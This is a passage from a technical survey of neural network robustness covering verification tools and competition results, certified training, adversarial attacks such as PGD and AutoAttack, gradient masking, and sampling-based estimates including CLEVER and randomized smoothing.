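Some tools also reuse results from finished parts. If α,β-CROWN has proved that the margin is positive whenever unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off, it can add a linear constraint that excludes this combination everywhere else. NeuralSAT uses a similar technique from logic solvers, which record each failed combination as a new clause. A 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN removes the pieces of a part that are already safe. Its developers report that this reduced the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on one set of control tasks.

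Other tools carry sets of values forward through the network. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which track how values depend on shared inputs and so include fewer impossible combinations of values than intervals do. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints to a zonotope and can represent both sides of a ReLU split exactly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. The runner-up, vibecheck, was new, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

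| Verifier | Bounds | Splitting | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with adjustable slopes and multipliers | Units or inputs, with extra constraints from finished parts | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming | Branch and bound on a GPU | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | Inputs in small networks, units in larger ones | 3 | 3 |
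| NeuralSAT | Relaxations | Units, with clauses from failed combinations | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | Star sets, and sampling for larger networks | Looser bounds first, then exact analysis where possible | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Inputs and units together | 4 | 6 |

### Choosing which part to examine next

If the region contains an adversarial example, the order in which the verifier checks the parts can determine whether it finds the example in time. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose the next part. The search scores each part by how likely it seems to contain an adversarial example and spends more time on the promising ones.

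*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) objects that tree search of this kind follows a fixed policy and does poorly if its score is misleading. It proposes choosing the order by stochastic optimisation instead, so runs with different random seeds explore the tree differently. It also describes an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, which treats each wrong class as a separate problem and begins with the classes most similar to the correct one.

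Random choices in branch and bound do not weaken the proof. Any part of the region the search has not yet chosen stays on the list, and the verifier cannot report the region safe until a sound bound has removed that part, so an unlucky order can cause a timeout but not a false proof. The tree search of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, samples changes to the image and gives only an upper bound.

The possible gain is limited, however. Ordering saves little or nothing on safe inputs, because every part needs a proof anyway. Safe inputs made up 1,493 of the 2,575 tasks that α,β-CROWN solved in the main track of the 2025 competition. Several verifiers also run a quick attack before they start to split, so a better order helps them only with adversarial examples that the attack missed.

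### What verifiers solved in competition

Each competition task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. The time limits for one set of tasks can total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and most teams choose a machine that has a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and there are no points for an undecided task.

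In the 2025 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 tasks, or 95 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since 1,080 came from one set of very small networks. In the extended track, which contains sets that fewer than half the teams voted to include, it solved 606 of 749, or 81 per cent.

| Task set (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per task | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
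| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
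| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

In the main track, 96 of the 124 unsolved tasks came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and another 27 came from a set with deliberately very short time limits. In the extended track, 75 of the 143 unsolved tasks came from the vision transformers, and another 49 came from a set that includes networks rewritten to have more unstable units but the same outputs.

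These shares do not carry over to ordinary images. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets left out every image that a basic version of CROWN could verify without splitting. The transformer set also leaves out images for which an attack succeeded. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than average. The VGG-16 tasks, by contrast, range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel.

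NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. But NNV includes a sampling method for large networks that provides only probabilistic guarantees, and the organisers counted 19 of the 190 answers as wrong when they allowed for small rounding differences.

The 2026 competition grew to 3,618 tasks with a combined time limit of 147.5 hours. Some of the new sets use a specification language that can describe several networks, or several runs of one network, in a single property. Ladner and colleagues also list SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries CROWN bounds without splitting. It came ninth of thirteen without using a GPU, partly because it attempted every set while some tools below it attempted fewer than half. Still, its result suggests that many tasks don't need branch and bound.

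### Which networks are within reach

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 tasks. Difficulty depends more on how many units are unstable in the region and how closely the relaxation follows the network. Both depend on how many inputs vary and how far they may move. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 tasks for a set of image generators, some with transformer layers, that had up to 68 million parameters. Only five inputs varied in these tasks, each within a small range.

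Small regions can make a proof easier to obtain but less useful. One set of 100 tasks concerns networks that recognise objects in a room when the camera moves slightly. Several tools solved at least 95 of the tasks, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A ReLU unit becomes linear after one split, but a product of two varying quantities stays nonlinear however finely the verifier divides the range, so more splits only tighten the relaxation. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, and the allowed change is one brightness step out of 255. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.

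No verifier in the competition proves anything about a whole large language model. The sentence-classification tasks come closest. In these tasks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only a small network that sorts these lists into two classes. The region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of rewordings of the sentence, so the proof applies to a new rewording only if its list falls inside the box.

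Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that exact methods also cannot handle networks that label every pixel of an image. A proof for such a network has to cover all the pixels at once. In their experiments, exact analysis with NNV ran out of time or memory once many pixels could change, even on a small network trained to imitate the original. Hashemi and colleagues were arguing for their own probabilistic method, but these networks are also missing from the competition's list of tasks.

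### Training a network to be verifiable

Designers can make verification easier by training the network for it. Interval training computes interval bounds at every step and adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin over a ball around each training image. In the example network, this would favor weights that keep x₁ + x₂ from changing sign or from having a large effect on the margin. Afterward, few units are unstable, and simple bounds often suffice.

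Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Certified Training*, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a method that computes intervals over smaller boxes inside the ball of allowed changes to an image. Ordinary networks classify about 95 per cent of these photographs correctly.

| Radius in L-infinity | Correct on unaltered images | Correct with a proof |
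|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | about 79% | about 63% |
| 8/255 | about 52% | about 35% |

Part of the loss comes from loose bounds. Training has to raise the computed bound rather than the true smallest margin, so it also penalises harmless weights that produce loose intervals. Müller and colleagues use smaller boxes to reduce this penalty.

The competition's two vision transformers classify only 60 and 62 per cent of the same photographs correctly. Interval training was a small part of the more accurate one's training, but this doesn't show that such training leaves accuracy intact, because that network also has an extra layer and was trained to resist changes only half as large. Both networks also lost some accuracy because they were made much smaller than ordinary transformers so that they could be verified.

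## Attacks and how close they come to the true distance

Exact verifiers cannot handle most of the networks people use, so most published robustness figures come from attacks. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and the distance from the input to any example it finds is an upper bound on the safe radius.

A failed attack does not prove that an input has no adversarial example nearby. This matters for a defence called Counter-Attack. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proposes this defence, which attacks every input it receives and rejects the input if it finds an adversarial example within a radius ε. Suppose someone has altered a picture of a cat by less than ε so that the network classifies it as a dog instead of a cat. The original picture lies within ε of the altered one and has a different class, so an exact search would always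 find an adversarial example, and the system would reject the altered picture. An ordinary attack may find none, in which case the system accepts the picture as a dog.

Some attacks produce a distance for each input. Others search within a fixed radius and are used to measure the accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. This figure can be too high but never too low, because a correctly classified input still counts towards it if adversarial examples exist but the attack finds none.

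### Following the slope

The fast gradient method computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error, all in a single step. For a linear classifier, no other change within an L-infinity distance of ε raises the error more. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD puts it back at the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within this limit, and a careful test repeats it from several such points.

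The reason for these restarts is visible in the two-input network from the discussion of exact verification, whose margin is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its safe radius around (0, 0) is 1.25 in L-infinity, so an attack with radius 1.3 can succeed. With steps of 0.1, the result depends on the starting point:

- From (0.5, 0.2), both units are on and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₂. The attack raises x₂ to 1.3, where the margin is −0.1, and has found an adversarial example.
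- From (−0.5, 0.2), the second unit is off and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 2.5. The attack lowers x₁ to −1.3 and raises x₂ to 1.2. The margin there is zero and so is the gradient, so the attack stops at a tie.

The attack succeeds if x₁ + x₂ is positive at the starting point and fails if it is negative. One random start therefore works half the time, and ten random starts all fail only about once in a thousand tests. For images, the share of starting points that work may be much smaller. If it is one in a million, a hundred random starts will almost always all fail.

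The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a nearby adversarial example without fixing a radius. It minimises the distance plus c times the shortfall, which is the amount by which the target class trails the leading class. For the linear classifier with a margin of 1 and a slope of 5 in L2, a move of length s in the best direction leaves a shortfall of 1 − 5s, so the total is s + c(1 − 5s). If c is below 0.2, the total is smallest at s = 0, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. For c above 0.2, it is smallest at s = 0.2, the safe radius. The attack therefore has to try several values of c. In a deep network, it can also settle in a local minimum and overestimate the distance.

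### Attacks that use only the outputs

Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights. Other attacks, such as DeepGame's tree search, only run the network on changed inputs and look at the scores. The simplest adds random noise and checks whether the answer changes. Marro and Lombardi tried this on small networks for which they knew the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. The nearest one that noise found was on average about 5 times that distance away for handwritten digits, and about 13 times for photographs.

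Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) makes better use of the scores. It picks a random square patch of the image, changes its pixels by the maximum allowed amount, and keeps the new image only if the scores are closer to a misclassification than before. The patches shrink as the search goes on.

Large jumps like these can escape places where the gradient is zero. In the two-input network, PGD got stuck at (−1.3, 1.2), where no small change lowers the margin. Setting both inputs to their upper limits gives (1.3, 1.3), which is adversarial.

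### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can stop gradient attacks without removing any adversarial examples. The rounding step in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER does this by making the gradient zero at PGD's starting point, so PGD never moves. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then check the result on the full network.

Large scores have the same effect. Many attacks try to raise cross-entropy, the error measure that most classifiers are trained to minimise. With two classes and a margin of m, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.27 when m is 1. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but it raises that margin to 1,000, and the slope falls below 10⁻⁴³⁴, which the computer rounds to zero.

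In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem obfuscated gradients and showed how to get around it. A later version of *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that over half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, were vulnerable (seven in total).

Marro and Lombardi offer a mathematical reason why defences fail so often. For ReLU networks, the attacker's problem of finding one bad input is NP-complete. They prove that the defender's problem, finding weights that make every input in the ball safe, belongs to a class that most theorists believe is harder. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular defence must fail.

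### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations less dependent on how well each team tuned its attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and raises cross-entropy.
2. The same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a ratio of score differences in place of cross-entropy. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.
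3. FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary between two classes.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradient.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks and found lower accuracy than earlier tests had in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

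AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defended networks.

A strong attack can expose networks that have learned to resist only a weak one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* reports results for photograph classifiers trained with R-FGSM, which uses a one-step attack from a random start. Under AutoAttack, their accuracy was 43.17 per cent at a radius of 8/255 but 0.00 per cent at 12/255. Classifiers trained with N-FGSM, another one-step method, still had an accuracy of 30.32 per cent at the larger radius.

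AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but the attack is not adapted to the defence being tested. In a 2019 checklist, Carlini and others recommend using adapted attacks as well as a varied set of standard ones. *Auto-ART* describes a recent dispute over tests of purification, a defence in which a generative model cleans each image before the network classifies it. Kassis and co-authors found that earlier tests had overstated the defence's robustness because those tests ran the random cleaning step only once and computed its gradients incorrectly. The review also reports that TRADES, a well-established training method, can hide gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates.

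Implementations of the same attack can differ too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks gradient attacks by how small a change they need when the number of network runs is limited. Such a ranking identifies the best available upper bound but can't be used to measure how far that bound is from the safe radius.

### Comparisons with exact distances

Carlini and colleagues measured this distance for a digit classifier with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten images and tried to turn each one into each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases. In each case, they started from the result of the Carlini-Wagner attack and used the solver Reluplex to find the true distance to within 0.001.

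In L-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases and found adversarial examples that were on average 11.6 per cent closer to the original input than the attack's. On a second copy of the network, trained on adversarial examples, it finished 81 cases with the same average improvement. In many cases the exact example was 30 or 40 per cent closer than the attack's, because gradient descent had begun by moving away from it. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step towards the exact example was enough for the attack to reach it. Random restarts may therefore miss an adversarial example that is easy to reach from the right starting point.

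The 38 finished cases are not typical of the 90. The attack's distance averaged 0.042 in these cases and 0.063 overall, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished ones. The 11.6 per cent figure therefore comes mainly from inputs with close adversarial examples.

Exact distances can also test a defence against all possible attacks. Reluplex finished on the network both before and after training on adversarial examples in 35 cases. Across these cases, the training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165. The average distance found by the attack rose similarly, from 0.042 to 0.18. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the training reduced the exact distance.

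Tjeng and colleagues instead measured how often PGD misses an adversarial example within a fixed radius. They used all 10,000 test digits and several networks, including four versions of one design, each trained to withstand changes up to a different radius. At a radius of 0.1, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 11 per cent of the correctly classified images that had one within that radius. At 0.4, it failed for 43 per cent.

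Most of the misses occurred when the nearest adversarial example was near the edge of the ball. PGD with one random start almost always succeeded when that example was close to the original, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the tested radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that if training placed many adversarial examples just inside that radius, the network would look robust when tested with PGD even though it wasn't.

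The largest comparison is by Marro and Lombardi, who ran seven attacks on 2,241 digits and 2,269 photographs and kept the nearest adversarial example that any attack found. For each dataset, they trained three network designs in three ways. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, and Marro and Lombardi computed the exact L-infinity distances with the integer program of Tjeng and colleagues.

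| Attack | Digits: average excess over the exact distance | Photographs: average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| PGD | 10.98% | 19.36% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.52% | 10.67% |
| DeepFool | 21.59% | 6.11% |
| Fast gradient method | 44.43% | 31.80% |

Combining attacks helped a great deal, because no single attack was best on both datasets. Extra computing time helped much less. A quicker version of the seven attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.65 per cent on one dataset and 2.04 per cent on the other. The average excess also varied between networks, from 0.26 to 8.76 per cent.

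The excess was regular enough that a straight line predicted the exact distance well from the attack's distance. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attack's distance. The corrected distance is an estimate, not a lower bound, because its accuracy depends on new inputs and networks resembling those used to fit the line.

All three comparisons cover only networks that an exact solver can handle. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs on which the solver would finish, and their photograph classifiers were right only 32 to 56 per cent of the time. They still had to leave out an average of 12 per cent of the digit results and 16 per cent of the photograph results, and 44 per cent for one network, because the solver had not found the exact distance. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021)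 reports that exact L1 distances were manageable only for smaller digit networks.

An excess of a few per cent has thus been shown only for small networks and carefully tuned attacks. It may not hold for networks with millions of parameters, and the comparisons provide no evidence that it holds for a defence that masks gradients.

### Verified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Larger networks allow a weaker comparison, between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within the radius. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. If verified accuracy were higher than accuracy under attack on the same images, one of the programs would have to contain an error.

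De Palma (2026) gives both figures for the same networks in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. His method, CC-Dist, combines interval bounds with adversarial examples and also trains the network to match the internal features of a teacher network trained only on adversarial examples. The figures are averages over six training runs. The verifier used branch and bound for up to ten minutes per image.

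| Photographs and L-infinity radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct with a proof | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |

At a radius of 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the verified accuracy of these networks by at most 1.35 points, so any larger gain has to come from a better network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what complete verification could prove. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that trains the network to match the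 teacher's output scores instead of its internal features. The paper reports verified accuracies up to 5.40 points higher than a feature-based method achieves in the same set-up.

The gap can also be very large. De Palma's teacher network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classified 73.26 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, slightly more than the student network that learned from it. But the verifier proved the teacher robust on only six of the first 500 test images (1.2 per cent), compared with 64.4 per cent for the student. The teacher may be robust on most of the remaining images, or AutoAttack may have missed many adversarial examples. The teacher's two percentages are not enough to tell which.

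Exact verification shows how much of the gap between attack results and proven bounds comes from weak attacks and how much from loose bounds. For each input whose classification the attack failed to change and that the bound failed to prove safe, it searches until it finds either an adversarial example, which shows that the attack was too weak, or a proof of safety, which shows that the bound was too loose.

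Tjeng and colleagues did this for the four versions of the digit classifier trained for different radii. The table converts their error rates into accuracies. The "earlier bound" comes from a relaxation that Kolter and Wong published in 2017, which was also used to train these networks.

| Radius | Correct under PGD | Exact accuracy | Correct by the earlier bound | Points due to missed examples | Points due to the loose bound |
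|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 9.76 | 13.51 |

The bound accounted for more of the gap than the attack did at every radius, but at radius 0.4 the attack still accounted for over 40 per cent. Treating accuracy under PGD as the true robust accuracy would have overstated that network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

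When the solver runs out of time on some images, it can only give a range for the true error rate under attack. For another digit classifier, with 500 hidden units, PGD found errors on 11.51 per cent of images and the solver raised this to 14.36 per cent, but 16.45 per cent were still undecided after 20 minutes each. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25 per cent in the second to zero. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent, and the undecided share fell to 3.23 per cent. This sparser network's true error rate under attack is between 15.03 and 18.26 per cent. That result doesn't settle the undecided images for the original network, because even small changes to the weights can move its adversarial examples.

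## Estimates and certificates from random samples

Random sampling can be used on networks of any size, including those too large for exact verifiers. Suppose a program draws N random points from a ball around the input, and the network classifies them all correctly. If the network misclassifies a fraction p of the ball, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/N. A million correctly classified points therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the network misclassifies fewer than three points in a million. A claim about the safe radius requires p to be exactly zero, which no number of correctly classified samples can show.

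The linear classifier with a safe radius of 0.2 in L2 misclassifies about 5 per cent of the points in a ball of radius 0.25 if there are two inputs, and a hundred draws will almost certainly find one of them. With 784 inputs and the same margin and slope, the fraction is about 10⁻¹⁷⁶, yet a single gradient step of length 0.25 lowers the margin from 1 to −0.25. The sampling result is therefore useful for assessing robustness to random sensor noise, but it provides almost no information about robustness to an attacker.

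### Why choosing the points better is not enough

Every method that only runs the network on chosen inputs has a limit, which a simple argument shows. A ball of radius R in 784 dimensions can hold at least 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) non-overlapping balls of radius R/5. One classifier could have margin m throughout the large ball, while a second is identical except inside one of the small balls, where its margin dips to just below zero at the centre.

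The two classifiers give the same output until a query lands in the small ball containing the dip. If the dip's location is random, N queries find it with probability at most N/10²³⁶, even if the program chooses each query based on earlier ones. So no program can certify the first classifier and reliably reject the second with a feasible number of queries. Gradients don't help either, because both classifiers have zero gradient outside the dip.

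Knowing a Lipschitz constant helps only if it is small enough. The dip requires a slope just above 5m/R, so a constant slightly larger than that rules out none of the 10²³⁶ places where the dip could be. The missing information has to come from the weights, as in exact verification, or from a change to the classifier.

### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

CLEVER samples gradients, so this limit applies to it. For each rival class, Weng and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

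1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each, in the norm that matches the distance.
2. Keep only the largest value. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its upper end point as the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the margin by this constant. If the result is larger than the radius of the sampling ball, report that radius instead.

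The score for the input is the smallest result over the rival classes.

The third step is needed because the largest sampled slope is usually smaller than the true maximum and never larger. In extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples follow one of three types of distribution under certain conditions, and the reverse Weibull type has an upper end point. Its cumulative distribution is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for values y below a, where a is the end point, b sets the width and c the shape. If the batch maxima cluster just below 4.9, for example, the fitted value of a might be 5. If the fitted end point is too low, the program divides the margin by too small a number and the score overstates safety.

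The theory fits ReLU networks badly. It requires the rescaled maxima to approach a distribution spread over a range of values. But Weng and colleagues prove that the slope of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, because the gradient is constant wherever no unit switches on or off. If batches were large enough, each would contain the steepest slope, so all the maxima would be equal and there would be no curve to fit. Real batches are far too small for this, so the fit reflects only the regions big enough to sample. A sample of 512,000 points will almost certainly miss a steep region that fills 10⁻²⁰ of the ball.

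Weng and colleagues checked the fit of the reverse Weibull curve with a standard statistical test, and the curve passed for at least 93 per cent of the images on every network. However, the test compares the curve with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect steeper slopes that no sample reached. It is also lenient here because the curve was fitted to the same data.

### Scores above known adversarial distances

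In many cases in the experiments, an attack found an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score. The table gives average L2 distances for attacks aimed at a particular wrong class.

| Network | Target class | Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, seven layers | random | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| Digits, same design with capped ReLU units | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
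| CIFAR-10 photographs, seven layers | random | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3 | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |

In the second and fourth rows, the average score is larger than the average distance of the adversarial examples the attack found, so some of the individual scores must be wrong. In the fourth row, the average score is more than twice the average distance.

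Weng and colleagues also compared the scores with attack distances image by image for three ImageNet networks. In L2, the score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack for at most 4 per cent of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15 to 25 per cent on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was usually small. These percentages are minimum error rates, because a better attack could show that more scores were too high. In L-infinity, no score exceeded an attack's distance, but the scores were typically several times smaller than those distances.

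An older method by Wood and Zhang, which estimates the constant from the slope between pairs of random points, did much worse. In many dimensions, the line between two random points is almost at right angles to the gradient. For the linear margin with a slope of 5 and 784 inputs, the slope between a typical pair is about 5/28, or 0.18, which would give a radius of 5.6 instead of 0.2. On the seven-layer photograph network, the method's average score for random targets was 2.50, almost seven times the distance to the adversarial examples the attack found.

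CLEVER is slow but feasible for large networks. One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on a single GPU, so 500 batches took about 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500. The estimate is therefore stable, but it can still be wrong if the samples miss the same steep region every time.

### Goodfellow's counterexample and the reply

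The rounding step in Goodfellow's counterexample makes every sampled slope zero, so CLEVER gives its maximum score, the radius of the sampling ball, which was 5 in the experiments of Weng and colleagues. Goodfellow argues more broadly that hidden gradients make CLEVER unreliable in the same way as they make attacks unreliable. A high score therefore can't independently confirm that a network is robust when a gradient attack has failed.

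The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover this case, because a rounded function has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant. But the user couldn't tell this from the sampled gradients.

Weng and co-authors replied later in 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They keep the rounding when they run the network but ignore it when they compute gradients, as an attacker would. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. In the linear example, this repair lowers the score from the radius of the sampling ball to 0.2. That is still slightly above the true radius with rounding, about 0.197, because an input is rounded to the next level once it has moved half a step. The repair works only if the user knows which operation hides the gradient.

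Checking CLEVER without relying on attacks requires a reliable value for the Lipschitz constant it estimates. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) compute an interval that is certain to contain this constant. They round every intermediate result outward, so the interval remains valid despite rounding errors. Such validated methods only work for small networks, but their results can be used to check the accuracy of methods that scale to larger ones.

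In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, CLEVER's average error was about −1 per cent, small but on the unsafe side. One estimate was badly wrong, near 127 at one stage of training when the values at the other stages were below 4. An overestimate like this makes the radius far too small instead of too large, but it shows that the fitted end point can be wrong without warning. They also cite earlier work by Jordan and Dimakis, who found inaccurate CLEVER results on parts of the input space even for small networks.

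### Estimating very rare failures

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the failure probability itself, for instance when the changes come from camera noise. Simple sampling needs many more than 1/p draws to estimate a probability p. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2019) uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones.

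The program starts with, say, 10,000 random points in the ball and keeps the 1,000 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among these 1,000 becomes the first level. The program then copies the kept points until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the level. It sets the next level in the same way, using the 1,000 new points with the smallest margins. If the level reaches zero after k rounds, the failure probability is about 10⁻ᵏ.

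For the linear classifier with 784 inputs, this takes about 176 rounds, or 1.76 million points plus the small steps between rounds. If the points in each round were independent, the estimate would typically be within about 40 per cent of the true probability of 10⁻¹⁷⁶. Simple sampling would need more than 10¹⁷⁶ points.

Webb and co-authors report that their method agreed with formal verification on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks. The method also estimates how common counterexamples are, while a verifier only shows that one exists.

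The method uses the margin to guide the points towards the failures. This works best when the margin falls steadily in one direction, as in the linear example. If the only failures lie in a narrow dip surrounded by a flat margin, the early levels don't guide the points towards it, and the program may report a probability near zero. The small steps can also leave the copies too similar to each other, which makes the error larger than in the ideal calculation.

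In 2021, Tit, Furon and Rousset turned splitting into a test of whether the failure probability is below a chosen limit. They proved guarantees for finite samples, assuming that the program can draw fresh independent points at each level. In 2023, they used the network's gradients to move the points towards failures more efficiently.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) took a different approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They replace the classifier with one that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input number and returns the class that the original network, called the base network, chooses most often under this noise. If the base network chooses that class with a probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

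σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve, as in the certificates for learning agents.

The proof considers the worst possible base network. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by r. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the region that loses the most, among all regions containing a share p of the original cloud, is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. Its share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, and this stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Every other region with the same starting share keeps at least as much, so the chosen class stays in the majority for such r.

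A two-class linear classifier is exactly this worst case. In the example with a safe radius of 0.2, noise with σ = 0.1 leaves the answer unchanged with probability Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent, so the formula gives the same radius, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The number of inputs does not affect this result because only the noise along the weights changes the margin.

The program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. It first uses a small sample to guess the most common class, then draws a separate, larger sample to bound that class's probability. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies in the larger sample get the same class, and the permitted error rate is 0.001. The lower bound on p is the value at which this result would have a probability of 0.001, which is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. This gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

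No input can get a larger radius from 100,000 samples. Even a million samples that all agree would raise the maximum only to about 4.35σ. If 99 per cent of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 2.3σ. In practice, a large radius therefore needs a large σ, which adds strong noise and destroys detail that the base network needs.

With this method, Cohen and co-authors obtained an ImageNet classifier whose predictions were both correct and certified for 49 per cent of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and co-authors raised this figure to 71 per cent by using a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images, to remove the noise before classification.

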